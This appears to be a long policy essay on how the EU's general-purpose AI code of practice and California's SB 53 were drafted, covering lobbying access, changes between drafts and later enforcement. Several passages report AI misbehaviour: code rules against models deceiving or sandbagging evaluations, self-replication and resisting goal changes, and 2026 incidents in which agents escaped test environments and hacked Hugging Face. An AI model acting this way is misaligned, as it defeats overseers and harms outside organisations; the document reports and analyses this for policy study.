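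Model providers could do all this and also speak directly with the chairs at workshops that were in effect closed forums within an otherwise open process. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the chairs would ask guiding questions, for instance about the companies' written submissions. The discussions followed Chatham House rules, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Fifteen of the companies reportedly invited, nearly half, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

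The AI Office had promised all participants high-level minutes of the workshops, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the Office never distributed them. Without minutes, other participants could not answer the companies' arguments, and outsiders cannot check which of those arguments changed the text.

Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own, but the chairs announced one only when the third draft was published (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said the organisers told participants that only minor changes were possible by then.

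The companies may have had even better access at the end. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in June 2025 that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and let only them see the latest version. Their opinion article offers no documents as proof. If they are right, this access mattered more than the workshops, because the chairs published no draft between March and July and nobody else could respond to the text under discussion.

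Corporate Europe Observatory also questioned the role of three contractors that supported the AI Office. Sources said the contractors reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had a contract to help French companies adopt a Microsoft AI product. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The ties were a reason for disclosure and checking, but they aren't evidence of bias, and the investigation gives no example of a summary that misrepresented a comment.

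### Outnumbered or privileged?

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued instead that the process had given developers a structural advantage.

The published participation figures conflict. CSIS reports that individual experts and academics made up more than two thirds of the first plenary, industry 21% and model providers 4%. European Partnership for Democracy puts civil society at 11% and industry at nearly half, with an unexplained "other" category. The two organisations probably counted different things. Corporate Europe Observatory says the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, so a count of organisations would omit hundreds of people who joined as individual experts.

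Google was right about the number of developers, since 4% of 1,000 is only about 40 people. But other businesses in the industry group sometimes had different interests. Publishers, for example, wanted payment for their books and were among the developers' main opponents on copyright. So even if industry had held nearly half of the seats, the developers would not have had a reliable bloc.

The number of participants matters little when most of them can only vote on questions. The chairs had several conversations with about thirty companies and, as far as the available accounts show, one late workshop with civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory has the better case on access. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* quotes a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, who denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants could engage "through the same channels". But the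 Commission's own announcement offered providers the workshops in addition to the working groups, which contradicts him.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* justifies the workshops on the grounds that providers are the "main addressees" of the code. Article 56 similarly allows the AI Office to invite providers to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others may "support the process". Drafters had good reason to ask developers how long an evaluation takes or which safeguards would fail in practice, because hardly anyone else knew. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, described the arrangement as a possible compromise in which civil society was included, though the Act did not require it, and companies got direct access in return. But none of this explains why other groups waited until spring for a workshop or did not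 receive the promised minutes.

### What changed between the drafts

The companies had privileged access but did not necessarily get what they wanted. The table compares the first two drafts with the final text on four issues.

| Matter | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks on the main list | Six: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Five, with automated AI research placed under "loss of human oversight" | Four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
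| Loss of control | One sentence on the inability to control powerful autonomous models | Examples added, including deception and evading oversight | Humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with a list of possible causes |
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing, with the conditions left open | Needed if the model may add risk or the company lacks expertise | Needed unless the model is similarly safe or safer than an earlier one, or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator |
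| Fundamental rights | Large-scale illegal discrimination on the main list, privacy as an optional addition | Discrimination still on the main list, privacy on a second list to consider | Discrimination and privacy only among the examples that companies use when looking for further risks |

The definition of loss of control became stronger during drafting. The final version lists causes including misalignment with human intent, self-replication, deception and resistance to having goals changed. Automated AI research no longer has its own heading, but the definition covers models that autonomously create or improve other models.

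The drafters also wrote practical rules on loss of control, a subject the US senators' roadmap had only left for study. Companies that sign must design evaluations to minimise the chance that a model deceives the testers, for instance by deliberately performing badly. The security rules cover the model itself as a possible insider threat and call for sandboxes, isolated computing environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere.

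Comments on the drafts can't explain why the code covers loss of control, because the first draft already included it. Some of the 427 early submissions may have asked for it, or the chairs may have included it on their own judgment. The choice of chairs probably mattered more than any single comment. The chairs' influence had limits, though. Bengio had wanted the US government to demand proof of safety before full training, but the code requires a full risk assessment only before a company puts the model on the market, with lighter tests during development.

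Outside evaluation was much more contested. In the second draft, the chairs reported three main objections from providers: there were too few qualified evaluators, the measure could turn into a system of official approval before release, and outside tests might be unnecessary and onerous. Some respondents wanted outside evaluation to be entirely voluntary, while others wanted stricter requirements than those in the first draft.

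The chairs responded by requiring outside assessors for a given risk only if a company could not show that its model posed no more of that risk than models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. The company could disagree with the assessors if it said so in its report to the AI Office. The assessors would therefore have no veto, which gave companies part of what they wanted.

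The third draft moved partway back towards the critics' position. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) welcomed a stronger requirement for independent assessments, starting before release, but objected that assessors were required to examine only the risks the company had already identified. The code therefore gave outside experts no mandate to look for risks they suspected the company had missed.

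The final rule is more like the second draft's than it first appears, because both depend largely on whether the new model is similar to an earlier one. The final text makes it harder for a company to claim similarity. The company must not foresee any materially different way harm could occur, and the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The company must also know enough about the earlier model to make the comparison. Companies release new frontier models largely because they outperform the old ones, so the exemption should rarely apply to these models.

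One weakness is that a company can compare its model with an earlier one that nobody has assessed under the code, provided the earlier model was on the market before the code appeared and the company has no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks unacceptable. Companies could also abuse the exemption for those that cannot find an evaluator, though the code requires them to search early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and to take the missing evaluation into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

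The code also says that outside evaluators should have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. For most risks and methods, it gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for the work. A general demand for "independent testing" would leave these details open, and the first draft had asked for help with several of them.

### Why discrimination left the main list

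Large-scale illegal discrimination was on the main list of risks in the first two drafts. After the second draft, Google and Microsoft sent lobbying papers to EU member states asking for it to become an optional risk. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained the papers and found that the two companies had worded the request identically. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of "other types of risk for potential consideration".

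This is a clear case of uptake, but it does not prove that the companies' lobbying caused the change, because the drafters also had a legal reason for it. The Act defines a systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, but discrimination can arise in much simpler systems. The third draft argued that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws, including those on data protection and online platforms, dealt with such risks better.

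CDT disputed both points. Recital 110 of the Act lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks these models may pose. CDT also cited research in which larger models processed African-American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers, so some discrimination may grow with capability. The other laws also leave gaps. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many rules for AI systems do not apply to the developer of the underlying model.

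The Act gives each side some support, since its definition favours a narrow list but its recital shows that legislators had discrimination in mind. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" about the third draft. In a joint letter posted by CDT (2025), civil society groups added that the change would make the code a poor basis for future technical standards, because it mentioned fundamental rights only for information.

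The final text names risks to fundamental rights as one of five types that companies must consider when looking for systemic risks, and gives discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression as examples. That is firmer than "potential consideration", and it partly matches what civil society had asked for. But a company has to assess such a risk fully only if the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, and the company makes the initial judgment on that. European Partnership for Democracy also wanted a separate category for elections and civic debate. The final text mentions democratic processes mainly as something that harmful manipulation could undermine.

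### What safety advocates lost

Catastrophic risks fared better in the drafting than discrimination, but the drafters removed several ways of checking what companies do about them. The first draft would have required each company to send the AI Office the same safety report that it used for its own decisions. Some respondents warned that lawyers might then insist on approving research into dangerous capabilities before staff could begin it. The chairs cited this concern when they dropped the requirement in the second draft. A company must still explain its decision, but it can write a separate document for the AI Office.

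The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also dropped the performance indicators. One indicator in the second draft had suggested that independent researchers should get access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. The drafters said they had strengthened the reporting commitments instead, and told readers not to expect indicators in the final version. The second draft also encouraged companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive passages removed. The final text requires them to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

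Companies did not win every argument about safety. Hugging Face had objected to the choice of systemic risks since the first draft, and its comment on the third, *EU AI Act*, repeats the objection. The company wanted developers to be able to focus on more immediate concerns. It had a place in the provider workshops, but loss of control stayed on the list of risks. Other developers may have cared more about copyright. A representative of a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright.

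The drafters repeatedly made concessions on copyright. Under the second draft, companies would have had to carry out "copyright due diligence" on data sets they obtained from others. Under the third, they only had to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Pfister Fetz and other representatives of writers had opposed this kind of weakening throughout. As with the American Action Plan, the group with the most direct experience of harm had little success, although this time it took part in the drafting process.

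### Who signed, and what the signatures cost

Because the code is voluntary, companies could demand changes in return for signing. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google also cast doubt on its participation. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that a code without signatures would be "a joke", so the drafters wanted to concede enough to get them. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some officials measured success by whether large companies signed, which strengthened the threat not to sign. The US government also put pressure on the Commission with a letter opposing the code.

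The Commission could instead have approved a stricter code through an implementing act and made it the official standard for judging compliance, regardless of who signed. Nemitz and Oueslati urged it to keep this option open. A company that refused to sign would then have had more to lose.

By 30 July 2025 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the code, while Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a summary of the process. The Commission's list of signatories, quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, also includes Cohere and IBM, and shows that xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the chapter on safety and security. The concessions therefore did not persuade Meta to sign. xAI's choice suggests that it found the safety rules easier to accept than those on transparency and copyright.

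### The code in late 2026

On 2 August 2026, a year after the Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect, the AI Office gained the power to enforce them (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). On 24 August it sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

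The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who wrote the safety chapter had asked the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They had also called for higher pay and active recruitment, modelled on Britain's AI Security Institute. Signatories' promises to test for deception are worth much less if the regulator's staff don't have time to examine the tests.

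Officials are still working out what parts of the code require. The European Commission's October report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It analyses the legal text, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a detailed checklist. So technical and legal advice can still affect the code's meaning after publication, without the plenaries and public drafts used when it was written.

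Loss of control has meanwhile become a practical matter for the regulator. In July 2026, days before the enforcement powers began, a rogue OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, which had wanted more attention paid to immediate concerns. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently, how these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The Commission has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

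In November three non-profits, among them The Future Society and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to enforce the Act and the code in full, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies report about themselves, and asked the EU to develop the ability to verify claims about computing power and test results. The checks that the drafters removed in 2024 and 2025 would have made some of this verification easier.

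Groups that lost arguments over the code can also reach officials through the advisory forum that the Act provides for. On 16 November, the forum's members elected two co-chairs, one for commercial interests and one, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT's European office, for non-commercial interests. The safety chapter recommends a review about every two years, with input from stakeholders and independent experts, so the first would come in 2027.

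## California's expert panel and the law that followed

California also gave outside experts a central part in its AI lawmaking, but they only advised, and legislators wrote the law. Governor Gavin Newsom announced the expert panel on 29 September 2024, the day he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law whose author said it built on the panel's report. Because both bills and the panel's draft and final reports are public, an investigator can trace each proposal and ask whether it entered the law because of the panel or because the bill's author, the companies or the governor already wanted it.

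### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the legislature's official summary of the later bill, SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, assess its risks, submit to outside audits and keep the ability to shut it down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

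These duties resembled what Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio had asked for at the US Senate's closed forum two months earlier. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern machine learning, supported the bill.

Wiener weakened the bill on 15 August with amendments that Bustamante, in a legal summary of the bill's progress, attributes to industry advice. The amendments removed a penalty for perjury and replaced a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which the governor and legislature would have appointed. By the test for uptake, the companies succeeded, but opposition continued. The Senate had passed the original bill 32 to 1 in May, and it passed the amended one 30 to 9. Eight members of Congress from California urged a veto, which Pho (2026) calls unusual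 in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected to choosing which models to regulate by their cost and size, because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks. He wrote that any rules should be based on evidence about where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

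The first of those objections supports covering more models, while the second supports requiring less of the models already covered. Newsom did not say whether he would accept compulsory audits, a shutdown requirement or a ban on releasing dangerous models if a future bill applied to a different set of models.

CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, was grateful for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as its global hub. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's co-sponsors, said in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that Newsom had given up the country's most promising chance to put guardrails on AI development.

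### Who sat on the panel

The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the governor had enlisted leaders in AI to help the state. He asked Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a lawyer who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, to lead the work. They called themselves the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

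*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), the final report, lists 23 contributors, including the three leaders. Fourteen came from Stanford, five from Berkeley and four from Carnegie. Most were computer scientists, lawyers or policy researchers. Another 24 people reviewed the draft, including Bengio, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and former US secretary of homeland security Janet Napolitano.

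The report lists none of these 47 people under an AI company, but several had ties to the industry. Li had co-founded a startup, World Labs, and Chayes had run research laboratories at Microsoft. Percy Liang, a senior adviser, had co-founded Together AI, which sells computing services for AI models. Li had also publicly opposed the vetoed bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, before Newsom made her one of the leaders. The leaders later had Bengio, a known supporter of the bill, review their work.

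The list contains no union, consumer group or civil rights organisation. Unions had places at the US Senate's closed forums, so the panel drew on a narrower range of people than the forums did, although it has a much better written record. The panel also left out AI's effects on work and the environmental effects of data centres, because it read the governor's request as mainly about frontier models. That choice favoured technical safety and gave trade unionists and environmental campaigners little to comment on.

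Judging by the affiliations given, nobody on the list was running safety tests inside a frontier AI company at the time. The panel relied on what the companies had published about their tests.

### What the panel recommended

The report starts from the "evidence dilemma", a term from an earlier report by an international group of scientists chaired by Bengio. A government that acts early may write useless rules, but one that waits for firm evidence of a danger may be too late to prevent the harm. The panel proposed regulating in a way that produces evidence, an approach it summed up as "trust but verify". Companies should explain how they manage the risks, because they know their own systems best, and outsiders should have the means to check.

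The case for outside assessment of AI companies rests partly on the history of the oil industry. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, oil companies privately predicted global warming quite accurately while telling the public that the science was uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues argue that outside assessment could have given policymakers the evidence earlier. They say they are not attributing the same motives to AI companies.

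The panel drew on this to give advice on several of the duties in SB 1047. It wanted companies to publish more about their safety practices, security and tests before release. Major developers had scored an average of 31% in one index for openness about how they reduce risks. The panel called outside risk assessment "essential", because company staff are too few and too alike to find every problem and contractors depend on the company for payment. It noted that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, and favoured legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith.

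The panel identified a gap in whistleblower law. Most protections cover reports of lawbreaking, but a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. The panel suggested that legislators consider protecting reports of such risks too.

The panel proposed requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to report them voluntarily. It advised starting with a narrow set of harms and widening it later, because reporting systems in other industries had been overwhelmed by trivial reports.

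The panel advised that thresholds should not rely only on the computing power used in training, which might work best as a simple first filter. A developer can estimate that figure before training begins, and outsiders can sometimes verify it. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, and the figure does not measure how many people will use the model. The panel also doubted the value of ordinary measures of company size, such as the number of employees, because a small company can build an influential model.

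The panel did not recommend a ban on releasing dangerous models, a general duty to test them or a shutdown requirement. It said it was not arguing for or against any particular bill. It suggested that a developer who tested a model thoroughly and published a summary might be excused from some incident reporting, which was the closest it came to recommending a testing duty.

### The feedback round

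The panel published its draft on 18 March 2025 and received over 60 submissions through an online form that stayed open until 8 April. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them, or at least 15 each. No group dominated the way individuals writing about copyright had dominated the docket for the federal AI Action Plan. The draft's writers could plausibly read every submission closely because there were so few.

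The form, however, was poorly suited to tracing influence. It asked broad questions, such as what factors would affect California's path in AI governance, and promised not to publish or attribute individual responses. Some respondents published their own, but without the rest, nobody outside the panel can count how many requests succeeded.

Bommasani and colleagues do summarise the comments and the changes they made, which allows a rougher comparison. Some commenters called computing thresholds necessary, while others wanted the panel to dismiss them more firmly, and the final report strengthened its criticism of them. Some warned that incident reporting would be costly and hard to run, and the final report put more emphasis on a narrow definition and mentioned the danger of reporting fatigue. Others wanted more on whistleblowers, and the panel added a discussion of people who are not employees.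 The summary treats requests for policy on particular uses of AI, worker training and public research money as outside the panel's scope.

The writers attribute the revisions to further review and the pace of AI progress as well as to feedback, so none of these matches proves that a comment caused a change. On computing thresholds, for example, the comments covered such a wide range of options that any choice the panel made would have matched someone's request.

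The final report's most important addition for technical safety was several paragraphs of new evidence. It said that evidence of models helping novices towards biological and other weapons had grown since March, as had evidence about loss of control. It cited a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and research suggesting that models can often tell when they are being tested. Much of this evidence came from documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published about their own models, so the companies' test results reached legislators through the panel even though they had no seat on it.

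Wiener used the new material at once, quoting the passage about the growing evidence in the July press release that announced his expanded bill. This is one of the few cases in these consultations where a specific technical finding can be traced from an expert text to a legislator's argument for a bill.

### From the report to the statute

In the spring of 2025, SB 53 contained only protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The state Senate passed this version 37–0 on 28 May. On 9 July, three weeks after the panel's final report, Senator Scott Wiener added duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents, which his office described in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Further amendments followed on 5 September.

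| Proposal | SB 1047 as passed | Panel's final report | SB 53 in spring 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Safety protocol required before training | Companies should reveal more about how they manage risks | None | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it |
| Incident reporting | To the attorney general within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users, narrow at first | None | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The public may also report |
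| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Consider covering contractors, and risks that break no law | Included | Only employees whose work concerns safety risks |
| Third-party assessment | Annual audits | Essential, with legal protection for independent researchers | None | No audit required |
| Testing duties | Risk assessment, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish information about tests | None | Publish information about risk assessments, with no standard to meet |
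| Liability | Attorney general could sue over serious harm | No new liability proposed | None for harm caused by AI | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own duties |
| Thresholds | Over $100 million in training costs, plus a test of computing power | Not computing power alone, and easy to update | Computing cost | 10^26 operations in training. The full duties also require annual revenue above $500 million |

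According to the official analysis, the two bills differ because Newsom had insisted on empirical evidence and on rules that could change with the technology, so Wiener took a "narrower, transparency-focused approach" that does not dictate safety standards. This explains why the release standard, the audits and the shutdown requirement did not return in the spring, but not what happened to the bill over the summer.

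The July text sent incident reports to the attorney general and let that office change which companies the law covered. Under the enacted text, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the state's technology department only recommends changes each year. The panel had wanted a way to update thresholds quickly. Legislators kept the annual review, but any change now requires a new statute. The analysis does not explain the switch, though it records that the Department of Justice expected costs of about $2 million a year and could not absorb them.

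Contractors also lost their whistleblower protection. Wiener's July announcement had included them, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. This change went against the panel's suggestion and matters because companies often hire outsiders to test their models. The summer version of the bill also required outside audits, but the final law does not. In an earlier article, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), Winshell attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying. The official record does not show who asked for these particular cuts.

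A company can still be fined for breaking its own published framework, for example by skipping a test it promised to run. But the company decides what to promise, and the maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the full duties.

### What the panel added

Most of the law's main ideas were older than the panel. SB 1047 had already included whistleblower protection, CalCompute, written safety protocols and incident reports. The two bills had the same author, and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored both. The panel's report was published between them, so it cannot be credited with inventing the ideas they share.

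Leading developers had also already promised, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, to publish safety frameworks, and Wiener's office said SB 53 turned such voluntary commitments into law. The bill's sponsors told legislators that its requirements were minimal compared with what companies already did. This helps to explain why the requirement to publish frameworks survived when audits did not. The industry was still divided over the law. Anthropic endorsed it, but OpenAI lobbied against it, and the official list of opponents includes eight business groups, among them CalChamber and TechNet.

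The panel's influence is easier to see in the design of particular duties. It proposed compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, and SB 53 has both. It urged "a tightly defined set of harms" for incident reporting, and the sponsors' letter to legislators describes the bill's "tightly defined set of critical safety incidents". It also warned about risks from models that companies use only internally. The law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of those risks. It also requires safety protocols to cover internal use, which the sponsors said directly mirrored the panel's report.

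The sponsors also said that other parts of the safety frameworks mirrored the index of developers' openness that the report cites. Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, and Percy Liang had helped create that index. Earlier academic work thus reached the bill through authors who sat on the panel. The sponsors had a reason to exaggerate how much the bill drew on the report and its sources, since the governor would find it harder to veto a bill based on his own report.

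That political effect may have been the panel's largest contribution. Wiener restored the safety duties only after the final report, although the March draft had covered the same subjects. He named the report as his source, and Newsom signed the bill. The dates fit his explanation, but a vote in the US Senate is another possible cause. In the weeks before the July amendments, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. If the moratorium had passed, Wiener might have had no bill to expand.

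Newsom may also have signed SB 53 because it required much less than SB 1047. His main objection to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, applies at least as well to SB 53. The newer bill's revenue threshold is also the kind of company-level measure that the panel had doubted, though the panel accepted that such measures can suit a law meant to spare startups. If his decision had depended on which models were covered, he should have vetoed both bills, so the lighter duties probably mattered more.

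The expanded bill had less support among legislators than the spring version, which no senator had voted against in May. The state Assembly passed the expanded bill by 45 votes to 7, and the Senate gave final approval by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### Too vague or too weak?

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, argued that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that "evasion of human control" was too abstract to regulate. It feared that developers would spend their time documenting speculative dangers, and that transparency reports would help competitors and attackers. The law addresses some of these concerns by counting a risk as catastrophic only if it could involve more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and by letting companies remove sensitive passages from what they publish. It still covers evasion of human control.

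Critics on the other side say SB 53 requires companies to describe their precautions but not to take adequate ones. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that no California law sets a standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Most of what the state learns still comes from developers. This description is fair. Legislators adopted the panel's advice on disclosure but left out the "verify" part of "trust but verify" by giving no outsider the right to inspect a model.

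### New York and Illinois

*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presented the law as a way to build public trust while encouraging innovation. Newsom also called it a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). New York used it as one within three months, with mixed results for safety.

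New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, before SB 53 contained any safety duties for developers. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She opened negotiations by proposing to replace it with text almost identical to California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators won back a few stronger measures.

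Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version set the threshold for covering developers at $100 million in computing costs for training (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026)). The amendments replaced that threshold with California's, which is $500 million in revenue, and lowered the penalties (National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026)).

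New York's version is still stricter in places. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's fifteen days. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. That office could adapt some requirements without waiting for the legislature. In this respect, New York's law is closer than California's to what the California panel advised.

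Illinois has since enacted a law on the same subjects, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with California's and New York's. New York and Illinois were already considering frontier AI bills that included annual outside audits when the California panel was writing, so their legislatures did not get the idea from SB 53. But once SB 53 existed, New York's governor, who wanted a weaker bill, could propose its text.

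Meanwhile, the federal government has tried to discourage such laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### SB 53 in its first year

The law's hardest test so far was the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, which began when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment. Pho reports that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta revealed similar escapes days later, and that none of these events triggered the law.

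The threshold is high because companies generally have to report a loss of control only when it leads to injury or damage of the kinds the law lists. The panel is partly responsible. It advised starting narrowly and stressed this more after the feedback round. It also described incident reporting mainly as a way to monitor models after release, whereas these models were still being tested. But in the same report, the panel warned about losing control of models inside companies and told legislators to keep looking for gaps and widen the criteria. Wiener now argues that the state should have adopted his original bill.

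In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking through another organisation's security, and to improve their own security throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a technology executive, Darren Kimura, who suspected that the cost would hold back smaller competitors. Andrew Ng had accused large companies of the same thing at the US Senate's forum. OpenAI may have that motive, but its proposal also addresses the gap that the July incident exposed, so legislators can judge it without settling why OpenAI made it.

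On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older laws for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes the complaint, which alleges that agents escaped the company's control over 80 times in tests. OpenAI admitted this to investigators, the complaint says, but had made only 27 of the cases public. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem and that the company had published detailed reports. If the complaint's numbers are right, most of these incidents stayed out of public view despite a law designed to inform the state about dangerous behaviour, and investigators had to find them by other means. The lawsuit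 is consistent with the panel's earlier advice to use existing legal powers against AI harms where they fit.

It is too early to know how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53, because the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised summaries until January 2027.

Several members of the panel have already reviewed the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) calls SB 53 a critical first step and says California needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents. Scott Singer, the panel's co-lead writer, was also lead writer of the review, working with Ziosi, Cuéllar and ten others. This is useful advice from people who know the law well, but they are partly assessing their own recommendations. Their later jobs also show how quickly experts move between advising, regulating and working for AI companies. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic,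 and another co-author, Michael Chen, works at the Office of Emergency Services.

California has begun to revive ideas it dropped in 2024 and 2025. Moses describes a new law that creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors, and another that will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered agencies to recommend policies on mandatory independent verification, wider incident reporting and "kill switches", which resemble the shutdown requirement in the bill he had vetoed. Around the start of December, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow the development of advanced AI, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

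## Citizens' assemblies on AI

California's panel consisted entirely of specialists, but in a citizens' assembly people with no special knowledge write the recommendations and specialists only advise them. Organisers have used this format to discuss AI in Switzerland, Belgium and the United Kingdom, and a committee of the Irish parliament has twice asked for an assembly on AI in Ireland. So far there is no sign that any of these exercises has changed a law.

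### How an assembly works

The assembly that met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 followed the usual steps, which the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes. The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, ran the assembly with the University of Geneva. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses supplied by the Federal Statistical Office. In reply, 734 people completed a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of them said they were willing and free to spend four days on the subject. The organisers then drew 40 of these volunteers by lot, adjusting each one's chance of selection so that the group would resemble the region's population in age, sex, education and political views.

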